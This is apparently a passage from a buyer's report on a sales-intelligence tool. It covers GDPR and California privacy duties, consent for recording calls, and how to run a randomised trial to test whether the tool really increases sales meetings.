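When the firm gets personal data from someone else, the GDPR requires it to tell the person what it holds, where the data came from and why it is using it. It has to do this within a month, or in its first message to the person if that comes sooner. A link to a clear privacy notice in the first email may be enough for Calder. But if the firm imports 5,000 European contacts and emails 600, it must still tell the other 4,400. The exception for disproportionate effort is hard to rely on when the firm has everyone's email address.

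Suppliers must also inform the people whose data they collect. In December 2024 the French privacy regulator, CNIL, fined Kaspr €240,000. Kaspr sold contact details gathered partly from LinkedIn, including details that people had chosen to show only to certain users, and it had not properly informed the people concerned. A customer should ask Common Room how its suppliers inform them, and ask to see the message.

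The firm also needs a legal ground for the profile. Business marketers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which Verum's *GDPR Compliance for Data Enrichment* divides into three tests. The purpose must be legitimate, the data must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not outweigh the firm's interest. Selling security software is a legitimate purpose, and a work email address and job title are easy to justify, but Calder's Reddit posts are harder to justify.

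Common Room can also link a sign-up made with a personal email address to a named employee. That person may have used a personal address to keep their employer out of it, and customers have to consider this in the third test. Passing all three tests doesn't remove the need for consent to cookies. Some EU countries, including Germany, also generally require consent for marketing emails to businesses.

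If Calder objects to marketing, the firm must stop marketing to her and stop profiling her for that purpose. Common Room offered a deletion interface before the sale, but an enrichment supplier or a Salesforce import could add her back the following week. The firm should delete a test contact, run its usual imports and see whether the contact returns. It will probably need to keep a short do-not-contact list to prevent deleted contacts from returning.

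#### California

Business contacts have had full rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) since 2023. The law covers companies with more than about $26.6 million in yearly revenue, and some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. Covered companies have to tell website visitors what they collect. Unlike in the EU, a company that buys contact details but doesn't sell or share them generally doesn't have to notify each person.

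If the firm turns on Vector and Vector may use the firm's visitor data for its own purposes, sharing that data could count as a sale under the CCPA, even without payment. The firm would then have to let visitors opt out. The Vector contract should specify how Vector can use the data.

California has stricter rules for data brokers, which are businesses that sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers must register with the state every year. Since 1 August 2026, they have also had to check a state system called DROP at least every 45 days and delete data about Californians who have requested deletion. Brokers can be fined $200 per day for each request they ignore.

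Common Room said in its 2021 notice that it never resells customer data, but that doesn't cover contact details from outside suppliers. Providing those details may make Common Room a data broker, depending on how it gets and licenses them. Customers can look up Common Room, Vector and their main suppliers in the state's public register, and ask any that aren't listed why.

When a broker deletes a person's data, the copy a customer has already bought is not automatically deleted. The CCPA's ordinary deletion right covers only data a business collected from the person, so Calder could make the firm delete its records of her form and page visits, but perhaps not a phone number it bought. Deleting all the data it holds on her is simpler and easier to explain to her.

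Another risk is California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. People have used it to sue website owners over tracking scripts, with mixed results. Knock2, which also sells visitor-tracking software, warns customers that the law may require consent before a script loads.

### Recording calls

US federal law lets one participant record a call without telling the others. California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential calls, and California's Supreme Court has applied this rule to calls recorded from another state. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation can be a crime. A firm that sells across states or countries should announce every recording and offer to continue the call unrecorded.

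Under Zoom's terms, the customer alone is responsible for notifying people that they are being recorded and getting their consent. Zoom may supply a sample notice, but the customer has to decide whether the wording is good enough. The notice should mention AI analysis as well as recording. The customer is also responsible for following telemarketing and anti-spam laws, which matters if it uses Zoom's Auto Dialer.

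Consent to record may not cover everything a supplier could do with the recording. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about Google's AI software for call centres, to proceed. The callers argued that Google was an outside listener because it was capable of using their calls for its own products, whether or not it did. The decision did not settle who was right, but it gives ZRA customers a reason to seek a clear limit on what Zoom can do with recordings and to name Zoom in the recording notice.

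### A trial

Before the sale, Common Room advertised a 30% increase in pipeline and sales cycles three times as fast for "AI-qualified opportunities". The second figure could be true even if the software didn't speed up any sales, because the AI may pick out deals that would have closed quickly anyway. A customer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning prospects to either the tool or its existing practice and comparing the results.

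The firm should split accounts, not individual people, because two colleagues at Marlow Stores may discuss the same email. It can first group accounts by size, industry and past contact with the firm, then randomly divide each group in half and use Common Room for only one half. Every rep should work on both halves and spend the same number of hours on each. Otherwise the tool could appear to improve results when the reps had just worked harder on the accounts in its half. Common Room will still collect signals about the other half, so the administrator has to exclude those accounts from its alerts and workflows.

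Before the trial starts, the firm should write down what it will count. A good choice is the share of accounts where someone involved in buying attends a meeting within 90 days. Emails sent are a bad measure because software can always send more. The result should include every account in each half, even those that Common Room never flagged. Someone who doesn't know which half an account belongs to should decide whether each meeting counts.

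The number of accounts needed depends on the expected improvement. If *p* is the success rate under existing practice and *q* is the rate with the tool, each half needs about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

accounts, for the same 80% chance of detection and 5% threshold as in the earlier test of the link between the two products. The rates in the table are invented.

| Measure | Existing practice | With the tool | Accounts in each half |
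|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings held, large improvement | 5% | 8% | 1,060 |
| Meetings held, 30% improvement | 5% | 6.5% | 3,780 |
| Deals won | 1% | 1.6% | 5,590 |

A firm would need more than 7,500 accounts in total to have a good chance of detecting a 30% rise in meetings, the increase that Common Room advertised for pipeline. A firm with 1,200 accounts could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 5% to about 9%. It could run the trial longer or accept a less certain answer, but it should not keep checking the results and stop as soon as they look good.

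Suppose the security firm puts 1,100 accounts in each half. It gets meetings with 55 accounts using its existing practice and 88 using Common Room. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.1 points. The tool therefore probably produced between 10 and 56 extra meetings, with 33 as the best estimate.

Suppose Common Room cost $40,000 for the trial, including setup. With 33 extra meetings, each one cost about $1,200. If one meeting in five leads to a deal that earns $15,000 after the cost of providing the product, an average meeting is worth $3,000. The 33 meetings are then worth $99,000, well above the cost. But 10 extra meetings would be worth only $30,000, and the firm would lose $10,000. The trial would be good evidence that Common Room brings in more meetings, but weaker evidence that it pays for itself.

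The firm should also compare complaints, unsubscribe requests and messages sent to the wrong person. If the extra meetings came with many more complaints, it could repeat the trial with a rep approving each message. It should agree on a short pilot contract before starting, because a trial is of little use if the firm has committed to a full year.
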